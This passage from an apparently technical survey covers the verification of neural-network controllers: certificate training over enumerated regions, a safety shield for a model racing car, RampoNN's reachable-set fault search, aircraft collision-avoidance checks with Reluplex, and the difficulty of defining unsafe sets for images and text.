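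The usual approach follows the gradient of V to find individual violations, trains on them and then calls a verifier. This search can miss violations, and the verifier then spends a long time finding one before training resumes. Enumeration-guided training instead uses many checked states from each region that its random forests predict. The table compares the two approaches, with results averaged over three runs. Coverage is the share of truly safe states that the finished network marks as safe.

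| Task | Gradient search: coverage | Time (s) | Regions: coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 219 | 97.4% | 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 5,793 | 94.6% | 1,287 |
| Model racing car | none | timed out | 61.6% | 1,729 |
| Cart and pole | 45.9% | 8,326 | 45.0% | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 7,955 | 69.9% | 1,732 |

Training on regions was two to five times faster on the tasks that both methods finished. The exact ratios are uncertain because gradient search times on the unicycle and robot arm had standard deviations larger than their averages. On the cart and pole, the violating regions have curved edges that the forests' boxes fit poorly, and coverage did not improve.

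Another experiment tested whether the regions themselves help training, or only the wider spread of samples. It replaced the regions with violations found by uniform random sampling. On the pendulum, training then took 1,934 steps instead of 1,563. On the six-dimensional robot arm, random sampling produced no certified network within 5,000 steps, while training on regions produced one in 2,129.

The researchers then used the racing car's certified network as a shield. At each moment, the shield predicts the next state under the main controller's command. If V does not mark that state as safe, the shield uses a simple backup controller's command instead. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time under the main controller, four times under the backup controller and never with the shield.

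The backup's four crashes are important because the proof was about that controller. The proof used a simplified model in which the free corridor has constant width, while the simulation included changing corridors, steering delay and disturbances. The proof also does not cover the shield's rule of braking whenever the predicted state left the certified set. The five successful runs are therefore evidence about the combined system and do not follow from the certificate alone.

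Engineers can also change the system around the network. After finding unsafe encounters, Julian restored safety in aircraft advisory systems by adding penalties to the network's scores during operation or by lowering the penalty for issuing an alert.

### Searching only where safety is unproven

Reachable sets can also guide a search for faults in ordinary control software. A program with k branches can follow kᴴ sequences of branches over H steps, so four branches and ten steps give about a million. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) groups these sequences into a tree and computes the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then uses a neural network model of the physical system to enclose the system's behaviour for each part of the tree.

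Each behaviour has a score that is positive if the behaviour obeys the safety rule and negative if it breaks the rule. If the lower bound on the scores in a part of the tree is positive, RampoNN discards that whole part as safe. If the upper bound is negative, every behaviour in that part is unsafe. A search program called S-TaLiRo then uses simulations to search the undecided parts for an actual failure.

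The physical models are networks with Bernstein activations, for which Tsujio and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than for ReLU networks. On a water tank, the enclosures were 88 to 171 percent larger in volume than the range of sampled outputs, compared with 324 to 21,927 percent for ReLU. On an engine model, they report an excess of 19 percent for the largest Bernstein network, but the volumes in their table work out to 1,901 percent. Even at 1,901 percent, the enclosure is much tighter than those of ReLU networks of similar size, which were too loose to rule out much of the tree.

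RampoNN reduced the time needed to find faults by up to 98.27 percent. In one test, a developer started with a one-line engine controller, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. The developer then added a second rule for high speeds, and RampoNN took about a minute to find a new fault in the switch between the two rules. A third version, with four branches, passed after 17 minutes.

Passing proves safety only for the parts that the reachable sets show to be safe, and only if the assumed limit on the physical model's error is correct. S-TaLiRo searches at random, so it cannot rule out a violation in the undecided parts.

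### When the unsafe set is hard to write down

All of these methods need a mathematical description of the hazard. This can be short for an aircraft. Julian counts an encounter as a near collision when the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. But no list of inequalities on pixels defines "a pedestrian is in the road", and no list of inequalities on words defines "this answer is dangerous". Manganaris and colleagues explain that every basic statement in signal temporal logic, a common language for robot requirements, must compare a number computed from the system's state with a threshold. An analyst who has only an image may have no such number.

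Some hazards are hard to write down only because their boundaries are complicated, and over-approximation can deal with those. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checks whether a network ever gives an advisory that could lead to an unavoidable collision when a better one exists. It derives the unsafe region from the aircraft's possible flight paths, which are partly parabolic, so the region is curved and non-convex. It then encloses the region in thin slices with straight edges and checks each slice with Reluplex.

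This took 42,032 queries and 11 hours, and 3,957 of the queries found a counterexample. Most of the counterexamples involved the advisory "clear of conflict". For encounters that started from that advisory, counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation. Engineers can use these results to decide where to improve the network. Because the slices are slightly larger than the true region, some of the counterexamples near its edges may be harmless.

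Tsujio and colleagues turn rules with several conditions or time limits into networks. In their example, an engine must always keep either its speed below 100 miles per hour or its rotation below 4,300 revolutions per minute. The score at each moment is the larger of 100 minus the speed and 4,300 minus the rotation rate, and the score for the whole run is the smallest of these values. Networks can compute maxima and minima, so a verifier can attach the rule to the model and bound the final score. This makes complicated rules manageable, but it still requires speed and rotation to be measurable.

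One option for cameras is to define the hazard by the physical state and model how that state produces an image. The runway-taxiing analysis defined danger by the aircraft's position and heading, and used a network to imitate the camera. This avoided having to define unsafe images, but the proof covers only images that this network can generate. Using a trained classifier to define "pedestrian" has a similar weakness, because any pedestrian the classifier misses falls outside the unsafe set.

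The other common approach is to check only inputs close to examples whose correct label is known, such as slightly altered copies of a photograph or a film review with one word replaced. The input set is then a simple box, and the unsafe set contains the outputs that give a wrong label. This works for classifiers, but it proves nothing about photographs or sentences far from the chosen examples. It also doesn't extend easily to systems that write free text, because a harmful answer can take many forms and may be harmful only in context.
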